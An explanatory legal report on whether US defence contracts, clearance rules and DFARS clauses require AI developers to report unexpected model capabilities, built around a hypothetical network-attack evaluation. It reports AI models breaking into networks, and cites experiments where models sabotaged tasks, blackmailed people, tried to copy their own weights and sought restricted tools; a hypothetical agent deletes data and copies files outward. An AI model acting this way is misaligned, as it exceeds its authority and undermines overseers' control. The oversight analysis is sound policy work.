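# Reporting AI capability findings to government under defence contracts and security clearances

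## Why governments want early notice of what AI models can do

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now supply them to defence ministries. Their staff sometimes discover that a model can do something nobody at the company expected, or something the company had not disclosed to its customer. Evidence of such an ability is a capability finding, whether or not any harm has occurred. Reporting rules determine whether the company must tell the government, which official to tell, and how soon. The detailed rules are mostly American, and they come from statutes, contracts, and the security clearances that let people and companies handle secrets.

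In a hypothetical case, a researcher with a security clearance works for a company that supplies a model to the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. She has the newest version of the model attack a practice network, a copy of an office system that the company keeps for tests. In one of twenty attempts, the model reaches the last server and copies the file that marks success, whereas the previous version never got past the second machine. She cannot yet tell whether the model worked out the attack or whether a colleague left a password where the model could read it. The company has not told DoD about such a skill because, until this test, it had no reason to think the model had one.

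### Findings and incidents

Planned evaluations, like the one in the hypothetical case, are the most orderly source of capability findings. Before release, and often at several points during development, a company gives the model a fixed series of tasks and compares its scores with those of older models. The staff are looking for a particular capability, but they may be surprised by how much of it they find. Training runs produce findings that nobody was looking for. A developer improves a model by letting it attempt many tasks and rewarding success, and an engineer reading the logs may notice that the model has learned to get around the limits of its test environment. Customers also discover capabilities, because they use models in ways the developer never tried.

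A developer may see very little of what customers find on a classified network. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used his company's tools in a particular airstrike on Iran. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* includes the exchange. It is a news report by The Intercept, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet sued to obtain. A developer that cannot tell whether its model was used in an operation will probably not hear of odd behaviour during one unless someone on the network reports it. That person may be one of the developer's own employees, since an amendment of 27 February 2026 to the agreement of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, provides for company engineers to work inside military units.

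An incident is an event that has already happened, such as a thief copying a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), an outsider breaking into the company's servers, or a model taking an action that nobody authorized. Investigators may get the details wrong, but there is a date and usually a victim. A capability finding is a claim about what a model could do in future, and the evidence for it may be a handful of test runs. Whether the claim holds depends on how often the model succeeds, how much help it had and how well defended the target was.

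The same episode can be both an incident and a capability finding. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Each break-in was an incident with a victim, and it also showed that a model could carry out such an attack with little or no human help, which was a capability finding. If the models had done the same thing on a sealed practice network, there would have been no incident to report, but the finding would have been just as important to DoD.

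### Clearances, contracts and the officials behind them

A security clearance is the government's decision that a person or company may have access to classified information. Officials investigate a person's background before granting one, and the holder takes on duties, including reporting certain events and contacts. A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before its staff can do classified work. It must also appoint a facility security officer (FSO), an employee who receives security reports from cleared colleagues and passes them to the government, which for most DoD contractors means the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The system's designers were concerned with spies, leaks and careless handling, and did not have in mind software that acquires new skills.

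Contracts create a separate reporting channel to a different official. In an ordinary procurement contract, federal regulations supply many of the clauses. A contracting officer signs for the government and has the authority to change and enforce the terms. A contractor with a strange result may naturally call the DoD engineer who works with the model every day, but that call does not necessarily satisfy a duty to notify the contracting officer.

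DoD also buys much of its new technology through other transaction agreements (OTAs), which Congress permits for research and prototypes outside the ordinary procurement regulations. An agreements officer takes the place of the contracting officer, and the two sides negotiate most of the terms. This lets DoD move faster and work with companies that would not accept the full procurement rules. It also means that the standard reporting clauses do not apply automatically. A company working under an OTA must make only the reports it agreed to make, unless a statute or a security clearance requires more.

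The researcher in the hypothetical case therefore has at least two people to consider: her FSO, who works for the company, and the contracting officer, who works for the government. Quite possibly neither has ever dealt with an AI evaluation.

### What DoD has bought from frontier developers

These questions became pressing in July 2025, when DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DoD did not promise to spend the full amount. The stated aim of the awards, announced on 14 July, was to develop agentic workflows, in which an AI system carries out a chain of steps with limited supervision. According to The Intercept, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". CDAO also described the four companies as studying the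 risks of frontier AI as well as its benefits, so DoD was to some extent buying their knowledge of what might go wrong.

The prototypes led to classified work, but Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up DoD agreement without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, and a federal judge later overturned the designation. According to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*, Amodei objected to the phrase "all lawful use" on the grounds that current law leaves gaps, such as surveillance through commercially available data.

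In May 2026 DoD announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to deploy AI on its classified networks. Oracle joined later, bringing the total to eight. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, which support highly restricted data (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks*, 2026). Several of the eight companies are known mainly for chips or cloud computing rather than frontier models. The staff who first notice a model behaving oddly may therefore work for the company that hosts it, while the people able to interpret the behaviour work for the company that trained it.

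An unnoticed capability in a widely used model would reach a large part of the armed forces at once. DoD said in a release, under the name War Department, that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its official AI platform, in five months. It said they had also deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, programs in which a model acts on a user's behalf.

### Strategic surprise, and the case for waiting

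The 2025 agreements give DoD's reason for wanting early notice. They describe frontier developers as having a clear view of the next wave of AI, and require the companies to forecast the risks of coming models "to avoid strategic surprise and to mitigate the associated risks". In military usage, a strategic surprise is a development that leaders did not foresee and that shifts the balance between states before they can adjust. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 is a common example from technology.

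If one American company has a model that can attack networks unaided, a foreign developer may soon have one too, and DoD would want to repair its own systems before then. DoD may also be running the model itself. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that helped The Intercept with its lawsuit, noted that technology which had recently hacked websites by itself was now informing DoD decisions.

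Governments can also want early notice so that they can use a capability themselves. DoD commissioned the prototypes partly to "improve military advantage", and a military might want to use a model that is good at breaking into networks. The phrase about surprise does not distinguish between wanting protection from a capability and wanting to have it. A developer could be willing to help with protection but reluctant to help a military acquire the capability.

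Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects the idea that the companies are the right people to ask. She told The Intercept that their risk forecasts so far have been light on evidence and have favoured dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. In the remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, she calls self-reporting a conflict of interest and argues for independent assessment. This is a serious objection to relying on company forecasts. It has less force against a duty to hand over a particular test result, because an outside assessor can hardly check a result that nobody has disclosed. But her objection would still apply to how such a duty worked in practice, since the company would decide, in the first instance, which results were worth reporting.

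The researcher has a different reason to hesitate. Surprising results are often wrong. Suppose a company tests a new model on 100 tasks that its predecessor never completed. The model has learned to do 2 of them, and the tests detect both. On each of the other 98, there is a 3% chance that a fault in the test, such as a leaked password, makes a failure look like a success. That yields about 3 false successes and 2 real ones, so any given success is more likely to be false than true. Now suppose the model had learned 50 of the 100 tasks. The same fault rate would produce one or two false successes and 50 real ones, so the researcher could believe almost any success. The test is equally good in both cases, but a success is less reliable when the capability is rare, which is also when it is surprising.

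A scientist at an AI company whose test suggests that a model can attack networks has good scientific reason to repeat the test before telling anyone. But checking takes days or weeks, and if the result is real, the Department of Defense (DoD) doesn't know about it during that time. A false alarm also does harm, because DoD might withdraw a system that people depend on and might pay less attention to the company's next report. The company can ease this conflict by reporting in two stages. An initial report gives what the company knows so far and marks it as unverified, and a supplemental report later confirms, corrects or withdraws it. This works only if the official who reads the initial report treats it as provisional.

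### What the law covers so far

Many of the reporting duties already in force concern incidents. DoD's standard contract clause on cyber incidents, for example, requires contractors to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it. Duties to report capabilities themselves exist mostly in drafts and bills.

A text on the New York State Senate's site defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four kinds of event: access to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model against its own developer that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The researcher's result fits none of them. The item on deception comes closest to covering a capability finding, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill (U.S. House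 of Representatives, 2026), has a similar exclusion. This is reasonable, because a company that tests for deception should not have to declare an emergency whenever the test works. But evaluations are where a developer is most likely to learn what its model can do, and these definitions leave out much of what it learns there.

Other proposals would go further. An AI incident reporting bill in the U.S. House of Representatives lists capabilities that could materially help offensive cyber operations, and that item does not require that anyone has used them. On 2 June, U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656). It would require frontier contractors to report "materially concerning model behavior" that they had not already disclosed to DoD. According to Defense One (2026), the deadlines would be three days for security breaches and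 seven for concerning behaviour. The researcher's result, if it held up, would very probably fall under S. 4656.

Existing law and contracts come closer to covering capabilities in two places. The defence act for fiscal 2026 has a section on assessing AI models, but according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, it assigns the work to DoD, which must set up an assessment team and a department-wide framework. The 2025 agreements commit the companies to briefings on model performance and to risk forecasting. The Intercept describes the forecasting as scheduled work, which differs from a duty triggered by a finding. DoD redacted an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment, so the agreements may contain more than the public can see.

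A change in the law would most likely come through the annual defence policy act, to which Congress often attaches other bills. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version for fiscal 2027 by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate had won 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 it needed, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the chamber was still at an impasse in early November. By early December negotiators had nearly finished a combined text. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, an article about chip exports rather than AI contractors' duties, reported that the text could be released within days. Any developer with a DoD agreement should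 check the final act for a reporting clause, even if the agreement was signed earlier, because S. 4656, for one, would have DoD add the clause to existing contracts within 90 days of enactment.

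## What a security clearance obliges people and companies to report

Two federal texts contain most of the reporting duties that come with a clearance. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3) applies to the people who hold clearances, and section 117.8 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR 117.8) applies to the companies that employ them. Neither mentions AI models, and almost every item in them concerns a person's conduct or the loss of classified information. Little in them fits the result of the researcher whose model broke through a practice network, but some of the wording is broad, and the circumstances of a test can matter more than its outcome.

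### What cleared individuals report

The Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, sets clearance policy for the executive branch. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information*, applies to anyone with access to classified information, including contractors' employees. It was signed on 14 December 2016, according to *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the director's office (ODNI). The directive took effect in June 2017.

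Everyone covered by these rules must report unofficial foreign travel, contact with foreign intelligence services, and close or continuing relationships with foreign nationals. People with Secret access must also report arrests, bankruptcy, treatment for alcohol or drug problems, applications for foreign citizenship, and any attempt to coax or blackmail them into giving up classified information. People with Top Secret access must report all of this and other private matters, such as marriage, foreign property and windfalls of $10,000 or more.

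SEAD 3 requires people to report these activities before taking part or, failing that, "as soon as possible" after the activity starts. Its only deadlines in days concern travel. For example, a traveller who deviates from an approved itinerary must report the change within five business days of returning.

Cleared people must also report certain behaviour by other cleared people. The directive lists eight kinds, including crime, unexplained wealth, unwillingness to follow security rules and misuse of government information systems. One item covers any activity that raises doubts about whether the person should keep a clearance. This part of the directive sets no time limit for reporting. Someone who fails to report can lose their own clearance and any job that depends on it.

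SEAD 3 directs reports to the head of the agency or a designee, but a contractor's employee normally reports to the FSO. Under the *Industrial Security Letter* (2021), guidance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the FSO then enters the report in DoD's personnel security system. The company must also have a written plan for receiving and handling these reports.

### What cleared companies report

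A company's duties were once set out in a manual, which the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) turned into a regulation that also incorporates SEAD 3. DCSA then oversaw about 12,500 cleared contractor entities. The regulation binds a company through its classified contracts, and it defines these to include any "contract, license, agreement, or grant" that requires access to classified information. On that wording, a developer that negotiated an OTA to avoid the ordinary procurement clauses would still have to make these reports if the work was classified.

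The current text of *Reporting requirements* in eCFR (the government's online edition of the code) covers matters ranging from changes of ownership to broken safes. The table shows the groups of requirements most relevant to an AI developer working for DoD, with the matching duties of individuals.

| Matter | Who reports, and to whom | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal circumstances and foreign contacts | Employee to FSO, who reports to DCSA | Beforehand, or "as soon as possible" after the activity starts; five business days for some travel reports |
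| Adverse information about a cleared colleague | Employee to FSO; company to DCSA | No period stated |
| Suspicious contacts | Employee to FSO; company to DCSA | "As soon as possible" for the employee; no period stated for the company |
| Loss or compromise of classified information | Company to DCSA | Inquiry begins "immediately"; initial report follows "promptly"; final report follows the investigation |
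| Espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversion | Company to the nearest FBI field office, with a copy to DCSA | "Promptly", in writing; a telephone call may come first |
| Cyber incident on an approved classified system | Company to DCSA | "Immediately" |

The regulation does not define "promptly" or "immediately" in hours. For losses of classified information, it allows the supervising agency to issue guidance on the reporting period, so a company should ask DCSA whether a specific deadline applies.

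The amount of evidence required also varies. A company must report even "possible" espionage to the FBI. For a suspected leak, the company first makes a preliminary inquiry, then sends an initial report if the inquiry confirms a loss, a compromise or a suspected compromise. Reports about employees need some basis in fact, because the regulation forbids reports founded on "rumor or innuendo".

### Testing the researcher's result

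Suppose the practice network holds no classified information, the researcher had permission to run the test, and nobody outside the company has asked about her result. She then has no suspicious contact to report. She has no personal circumstance to report either, because the result doesn't concern her finances, travel or relationships.

eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions* defines adverse information as information about a cleared employee's integrity or character, their ability to protect secrets, or the possibility that they are an insider threat. A model is not an employee, so its behavior alone does not meet this definition. If a colleague left a password where the model could read it, he may have spoiled the experiment, but on an unclassified test network he has probably not committed a security violation. That term requires a breach of the regulation that could reasonably lead to the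 loss or compromise of classified information.

A compromise is an unauthorized disclosure of classified information, and the file the model copied was a dummy, so copying it was not a compromise. Sabotage is slightly harder to rule out because the regulation neither defines the word nor requires that a human commit the act. A company might conceivably have to report to the FBI if a model deliberately damaged its systems, but not if the model attacked a purpose-built target on the researcher's instructions.

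The rule on cyber incidents comes closest. It defines an incident as actions taken through computer networks that have "an actual or potentially adverse effect" on an information system or its contents. A model breaking into a server fits that description quite well, and the definition has no exception for authorized tests. But companies must report immediately only if the incident involves a classified system that DCSA has approved, and the researcher's practice network is not one. For unclassified systems, the regulation refers the company to its contract, which may contain DoD's 72-hour cyber clause.

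On a plain reading, then, no group covers the result. Better evidence would not change that, because even if the model succeeded in all twenty attempts, the company would still have no lost secret, suspect employee or attack on a classified system to report.

### Facts that would make a report necessary

The answer changes when classified information is involved. If the company repeats the test on an approved classified system and the model copies a real document to an unclassified server, the company must start an inquiry immediately and, once the inquiry confirms the leak, promptly send an initial report. It must also immediately report the episode as a cyber incident, including a description of "the technique or method used". DCSA would learn a good deal about what the model can do from that description of the incident.

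The researcher and her company may also have to report outside interest in the result. A stranger at a conference, for example, might press her for details of how the model reached the last server. SEAD 3 requires individuals to report attempts to obtain classified information or other information that the law forbids them to disclose, and an unclassified test result may be neither. The company has a broader duty to report efforts by anyone, of any nationality, "to elicit information from" a cleared employee, and the rule does not limit this to classified information. The researcher should therefore tell her FSO even if she doubts that SEAD 3 requires it. If the company suspects that a foreign intelligence service is behind the questions, it may also have to report possible espionage to the FBI.

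It is less clear whether a researcher must report a colleague who conceals a finding. Suppose a cleared engineer saw the same behaviour a month earlier and deleted the logs. This could show an unwillingness to follow security rules, or misuse of an information system if the logs belonged to the government. In either case, SEAD 3 would require the researcher to report him, and the company would have to consider whether his conduct was adverse information. But an engineer who thought the result was a fault in the test and never wrote it up has made an ordinary scientific judgement, though possibly a wrong one. The researcher's duty also covers only colleagues with clearances, and many engineers at a commercial developer may have none.

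None of these cases requires a report of the capability itself. The best argument that a clearance can require a company to report a capability finding itself rests on a provision about prime contractors, which hold the main contract with the government, and their subcontractors. Under the eCFR text, a subcontractor must report any information that "may indicate that classified information cannot be adequately protected" by its prime contractor. Prime contractors have a similar duty regarding their subcontractors. The regulation defines information as "any knowledge that can be communicated", which plainly includes a test result.

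This provision could matter when one company trains a model and another hosts it. Suppose the developer is a subcontractor to a cloud company that runs the model on its own classified system, and a test shows that the model can escape from the kind of isolation the cloud company uses. The developer then has information that may indicate a weakness in its prime contractor's protection of secrets, even if nothing has leaked. A general paragraph of the same regulation also suggests a duty to report, since it requires contractors to give the agency complete information for judging whether classified information is adequately protected.

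There are good reasons to read these provisions narrowly. The one on contractors and subcontractors appears under the heading "Unsatisfactory conditions", and its drafters were probably thinking of poor locks and poor management. One success in twenty against a copy of an office network is also weak evidence about the defences of a particular classified system. The argument for reporting is strongest when the tested model already runs on the classified system and the test reproduces that system's controls. It does not support a duty to report every new ability. For example, a finding that a model had become good at designing drones would not help DCSA judge whether classified files are safe.

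A company that cannot settle the question can ask its supervising agency for an interpretation under eCFR's *Procedures*, section 117.7 of the same title. For DoD work, that agency is DCSA. It would be sensible to ask before a real case arises and to describe the type of finding in general terms.

### Whether an AI agent can be an insider threat

Cleared companies must run an insider threat programme, which gathers and reports signs that someone with legitimate access might do harm. If "someone" included software, many capability findings would become reportable, such as evidence that a model could copy files without permission.

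The regulation defines an insider more narrowly, as "cleared contractor personnel with authorized access", and an insider threat as the risk that such a person will use "his or her" access to do harm.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that this leaves a gap. The authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. They argue that insider risk requires only authorized access and actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider intends harm. Models on classified networks have that access, and in experiments models have sabotaged tasks, blackmailed people, tried to copy their own weights and secretly sought access to restricted tools. The authors acknowledge that these adversarial tests do not show that models will behave the same way in use. They want the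 government to test and monitor models continuously, and to define the behaviour that would disqualify a model from access.

The comparison is persuasive as a case for monitoring models on government networks, but less useful for deciding what a developer must report today. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing programmes may not naturally cover AI models, because most of the definitions refer to persons. Their own two-part test would also miss the researcher's model, which is a new version in a company laboratory with no access to government information. The model would become an insider only when DoD deployed it.

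Official advice has moved somewhat closer to their position. On 30 April 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced joint guidance with Australian and other partners, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance warns that controls designed for people may not work well for autonomous agents, and it lists unexpected behaviour as one of five main categories of risk. An unofficial summary, S2i2's *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, says a compromised agent, meaning one that an attacker has manipulated or taken over, can function as an insider threat. That is a different problem from a model that turns out to be more capable than its developer thought.

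The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency, revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) links the revision to the growing number of AI agents inside organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* describes the new AI material more narrowly, as covering the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people. At an event covered in MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies' 'Most Dangerous Insider Threat,' Experts Warn*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio applied that phrase to the agents that federal agencies are deploying.

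The joint guidance and the revised guide are advice, so they do not change the regulation's definition of an insider threat. A contractor's duty to report insider threats to DCSA still depends on that definition, which covers only people.

### What the nondisclosure agreement adds

Before seeing classified information, the researcher must sign Standard Form 312 (SF 312), the Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement. She promises never to give classified information to anyone the government has not authorized to receive it. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must check with an authorized official before disclosing it. The promise still binds her after she leaves the job.

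SF 312 restricts what a researcher may disclose and to whom, but it does not create a general duty to volunteer discoveries. It forbids disclosure only to people without authorization, so she can still report a result to the right official, though she needs to make sure that the official is authorized. Under the regulation, an authorized person has a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. Her own FSO may not have a need to know for some programmes. If the result might be classified, she should first tell the FSO only that she has something to report, and ask who may hear the details.

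AI developers often release test results alongside a new model, but DCSA reminds contractors in its letter that the government must review even unclassified information about a classified contract before they make it public. This restriction might apply to a test result from work on a classified contract, though it would not normally apply to the same result from purely commercial testing.

### Duties outside the published rules

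SEAD 3 sets a minimum, and agency heads may demand more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which grants its own clearances, is a public example. NRC's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* requires most reports within five days of the event, whereas SEAD 3 requires them only "as soon as possible". The commission also requires reports of civil court cases and outside jobs that create a conflict of interest. These additions don't concern technology, but they show how easily an agency can extend the list.

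Contracts can also add reporting duties. The agency that awards a classified contract attaches a security specification, which for the Department of Defense is DD Form 254. In the preamble to its 2020 rule, the department cautioned that this form is not always complete and that other parts of a contract sometimes contain further security requirements. DCSA tells companies with extra reporting duties to ask the contracting agency when and where to send the reports.

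Reporting duties are hardest to assess from outside in special access programmes, which protect particularly sensitive information with controls beyond those for ordinary Top Secret material. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid* refers contractors to their government customers for the foreign travel rules for staff in these programmes, and for any additional reporting that a contract requires. A programme's security rules may be classified, so one may already require developers to report unexpected model behaviour. The researcher's company can rule this out only if someone with access to the programme checks its rules and the full contract, including any classified attachments.

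## What existing contract terms require

A defence contract can impose reporting duties that no clearance rule mentions, and a company may have to read well beyond the signed agreement to find them. An ordinary procurement contract lists much of its binding text only by clause number and date, so the company has to look up each clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which applies across the government, or in DoD's supplement to it, the DFARS. Other duties are in the statement of work, the list of documents the company must deliver, and later amendments. In other transaction agreements (OTAs), the negotiated articles and attachments matter more than these standard clauses.

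For each term, the reader needs to establish what event it covers, which systems or work it applies to, when the time limit starts, and who must receive the report. It is best to do this before there is a finding to report, because some time limits are only three days.

A developer may also have several agreements with DoD at once. *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, by Poulson, describes a $3.5 million contract for AI platform training that OpenAI held in addition to its 2025 award. The people who test a model may not know about a reporting duty that colleagues accepted in a different agreement. Poulson points out that OTAs do not appear on USASpending.gov, the public database of federal awards, so outsiders know even less.

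### DoD's cyber incident clause

The best-known reporting duty in defence contracts is in DFARS 252.204-7012. DoD's subpart *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* uses that number for the clause. But the government began rewriting its procurement regulations in 2025, and agencies can change a clause through a "class deviation" before the published regulation is updated. A company should therefore rely on the number, date and text in its own contract.

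Contracting officers put the clause in most DoD contracts, but not in those solely for commercial off-the-shelf items, which DoD exempted in its final rule in the Federal Register (2016). These are items that a company sells widely to the public and offers to the government unchanged. An ordinary chatbot subscription might qualify, but a model adapted for military customers probably would not. Anthropic, for example, mentioned its "Claude Gov models" when it announced its 2025 award. In the same announcement, it described the award as a two-year prototype OTA, so the clause would apply to that work only if the two sides had agreed to include it.

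As in the regulation for cleared companies, a cyber incident means actions taken through computer networks that have an actual or potentially adverse effect on a system or its information, but the clause also names actions that result in a compromise. However, the clause applies to a "covered contractor information system", which is an unclassified system that is owned by the contractor or operated for it and that holds or handles covered defense information.

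Covered defense information is unclassified information that the holder must protect under law or government policy. Either DoD marked it and supplied it for the contract, or the contractor collected, developed or used it in support of the contract. A contractor must report an incident that affects this information, the system holding it, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical.

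The contractor must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, as the advisory firm Baker Tilly explains, and the clause has no exception for weekends. Aprio's *What Are the Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements for Department of Defense Contractors?* (2021) quotes the passage that requires a report when the contractor "discovers" an incident. The contractor must also look for evidence that protected information has been compromised, and identify the computers, data and user accounts involved.

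Companies report to DoD through the online portal DIBNet. According to the IT vendor Serenit, the report must identify the company and the affected contracts and systems, describe the incident and any data at risk, and list the actions taken so far. A subcontractor reports directly to DoD and gives the incident number to the prime contractor. So when one company trains a model and another hosts it, the developer cannot assume that the host's report will satisfy its own duty.

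The clause also requires the contractor to keep images (exact copies of the contents) of the affected systems, along with any relevant monitoring or network traffic data. It must keep this material for at least 90 days after submitting the report so that DoD can request or decline it. The drafters were thinking of conventional break-ins. An image of a damaged server may show which files changed, but not why a model changed them. If a model caused the incident, the company should also keep the exact version of the model, its instructions, and the record of every command it issued, because DoD and the company may be unable to reproduce what happened without them.

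### When a model's own action is a cyber incident

The definition does not require a human attacker, an outsider or bad intent. Suppose a developer uses its own coding agent to maintain an unclassified server that holds engineering data for a DoD contract. The agent deletes a directory, then copies several files to an outside storage account. The deletion has an adverse effect on the information. The copying is probably a compromise, because the clause defines compromise to include copying information to unauthorized media. The developer must report within 72 hours, even if the agent used a valid login and was trying to complete an ordinary task.

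By contrast, the researcher's practice network held no defence information, so it was not a covered system and her company would have nothing to report under this clause.

The wording does not support treating evidence of a dangerous skill as a "potentially adverse effect". The definition requires actions that have already happened, and "potentially" describes the effect of those actions. A model that could enter a covered system but has never done so is therefore outside the definition. If a model has entered one without permission, the contractor should report the entry even if it can find no damage.

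The answer for the researcher could depend on where the test material came from. Under the 2025 agreements, DoD may give developers benchmark datasets, which are sets of tasks for measuring a model's performance. If the company put a dataset containing controlled information on the practice network, the network would become a covered system. The company could argue that it need not report the attack because it had authorized it, and contractors do not ordinarily report their own security tests as incidents. That argument is reasonable as long as the model attacked only permitted targets, but the company could hardly claim to have authorized an attack on a machine that the test plan excluded.

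The clause also leaves a gap when a model harms somebody else. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 fit the definition of a cyber incident, since their models entered other companies' networks. But a contractor must report only when an incident affects its own covered systems or its operationally critical support. A developer whose model broke into an unrelated business would not have to tell DoD under this clause. If the victim were a defence contractor with covered information on the affected system, it would have to report the incident, and DoD might first learn about the model that way.

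The clause also excludes most activity on DoD's classified networks, because the 2016 rule limited covered systems to unclassified ones. A company that runs a cloud service for DoD may also have a separate clause in its contract, DFARS 252.239-7010, which requires it to report cyber incidents related to that service. That clause doesn't require the company to report a finding without an incident either.

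A capability finding can be information that the company must protect. The DFARS lists data sets, technical reports, studies and source code as examples of technical information, and some technical information with a military use is controlled. A report on how a DoD version of a model attacks networks could well be controlled if the company wrote it for the contract. The company might then have no duty under this clause to report the finding, but it would have to tell DoD within 72 hours of discovering that someone had stolen the document.

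### Invention disclosure

Research contracts usually require a company to disclose inventions so that the government can use what it paid for. Under FAR 52.227-11, the standard patent clause for contractors that keep ownership of their inventions, the company must disclose an invention to the contracting officer within two months after the inventor discloses it in writing to the employees responsible for patents. DoD has its own clause for large companies, DFARS 252.227-7038, so a frontier developer should check which clause it has accepted.

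Neither clause applies automatically to an OTA. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for DoD, uses a model OTA that allows four months instead of two, counted from the same internal disclosure. Suppose an engineer perfects a new training method on 1 March and writes to the company's patent staff about it on 1 June. The company would have to report it by 1 August under the FAR clause or by 1 October under the DARPA terms, five or seven months after the work was done.

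The FAR clause defines an invention as an "invention or discovery" that is or may be patentable. The discovery that a model can attack networks therefore counts only if patent law could protect it. Patents cover things such as processes and machines, and an inventor must have a definite idea of how the invention works. A researcher who finds a capability that emerged in training, without anyone having aimed for it, has observed what the model can do but has not conceived a new way of doing it.

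The method that produced the capability is more likely to qualify as an invention than the capability itself. A new training procedure that made the model much better at long tasks may be patentable, and so may the software around the model that stores its notes and decides which tool it uses next. The disclosure must contain enough technical detail to give a clear understanding of the invention, and an engineer explaining why the method is useful would probably mention what the model can now do. DoD might therefore learn about a capability from a patent disclosure, though months late and possibly in an office that has no interest in AI risk.

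A US appeals court held in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under American patent law. If the model devised a new attack technique and no employee contributed to the idea, there may be no inventor to make the written disclosure that starts the deadline. If an employee recognized the technique and developed it further, the company's patent lawyers would have to decide whether that contribution made the employee an inventor.

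These duties also apply only to inventions made under the contract, which usually means that someone conceived the invention, or first made it work, while doing the contracted work. Frontier developers train their main models for commercial customers and largely with their own money, so most of their new methods would fall outside a DoD agreement. But a method the company conceived earlier would be covered if it first got the method to work during a DoD project. Companies therefore need to record which project paid for each experiment, because this may be impossible to work out a year later.

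### Progress reports and other deliverables

Routine reporting requirements are easier to overlook than incident clauses, but they may be more likely to cover a capability finding. A procurement contract often includes a Contract Data Requirements List, which sets out every document the company must deliver, how often, and to whom. It may require, for example, a monthly progress report and a test report after each evaluation. If the researcher ran her test as part of the contracted work and the list requires its results, the company must deliver them whether or not they are surprising.

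DARPA's research agreements typically require quarterly reports on technical progress, including problems and major developments. A model's unexpected ability to attack a network would be a major development in most projects. But a company that discovered this ability the day after submitting a report might not have to mention it for another three months.

OTAs often divide the work into milestones, with a payment for each. The US Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements*, a non-defence template for research partnerships, makes funding for later milestones depend on the department's approval of earlier ones. A milestone report has to show that the company did what it promised, but it may leave out anything else the model learned. If the milestone is a logistics assistant that answers 90% of test questions correctly, a report can meet every requirement without mentioning that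 the assistant also gained access to a restricted database. A developer that wants a clear duty to report, or a government that wants reliable notice, would do better to add a contract term requiring each report to describe unexpected model behaviour.

Whether a finding is due as a deliverable depends mainly on whether the deliverable covers the model that produced it. An evaluation of the version that DoD uses may be a contract deliverable, while an evaluation of next year's commercial model is probably not, even if the same team runs both. The researcher tested a version that DoD had not yet received, so her result would be due only if the statement of work covered future versions or research on the whole model family.

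### The agreements with four frontier developers

The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI address future models. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has published the contract documents that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit, although DoD heavily redacted many of them.

All four agreements contain a two-way "information sharing" provision. DoD may give the companies benchmark datasets and briefings on military missions and threats and on its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on DoD's strategies and take part in technical exchange meetings and tabletop exercises, in which officials and engineers work through an imagined crisis. They also offer briefings on how their frontier models perform, on current or likely uses, or on where the technology is heading. Google also briefs DoD on adversaries' AI tactics. These briefings take place in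 both classified and unclassified settings.

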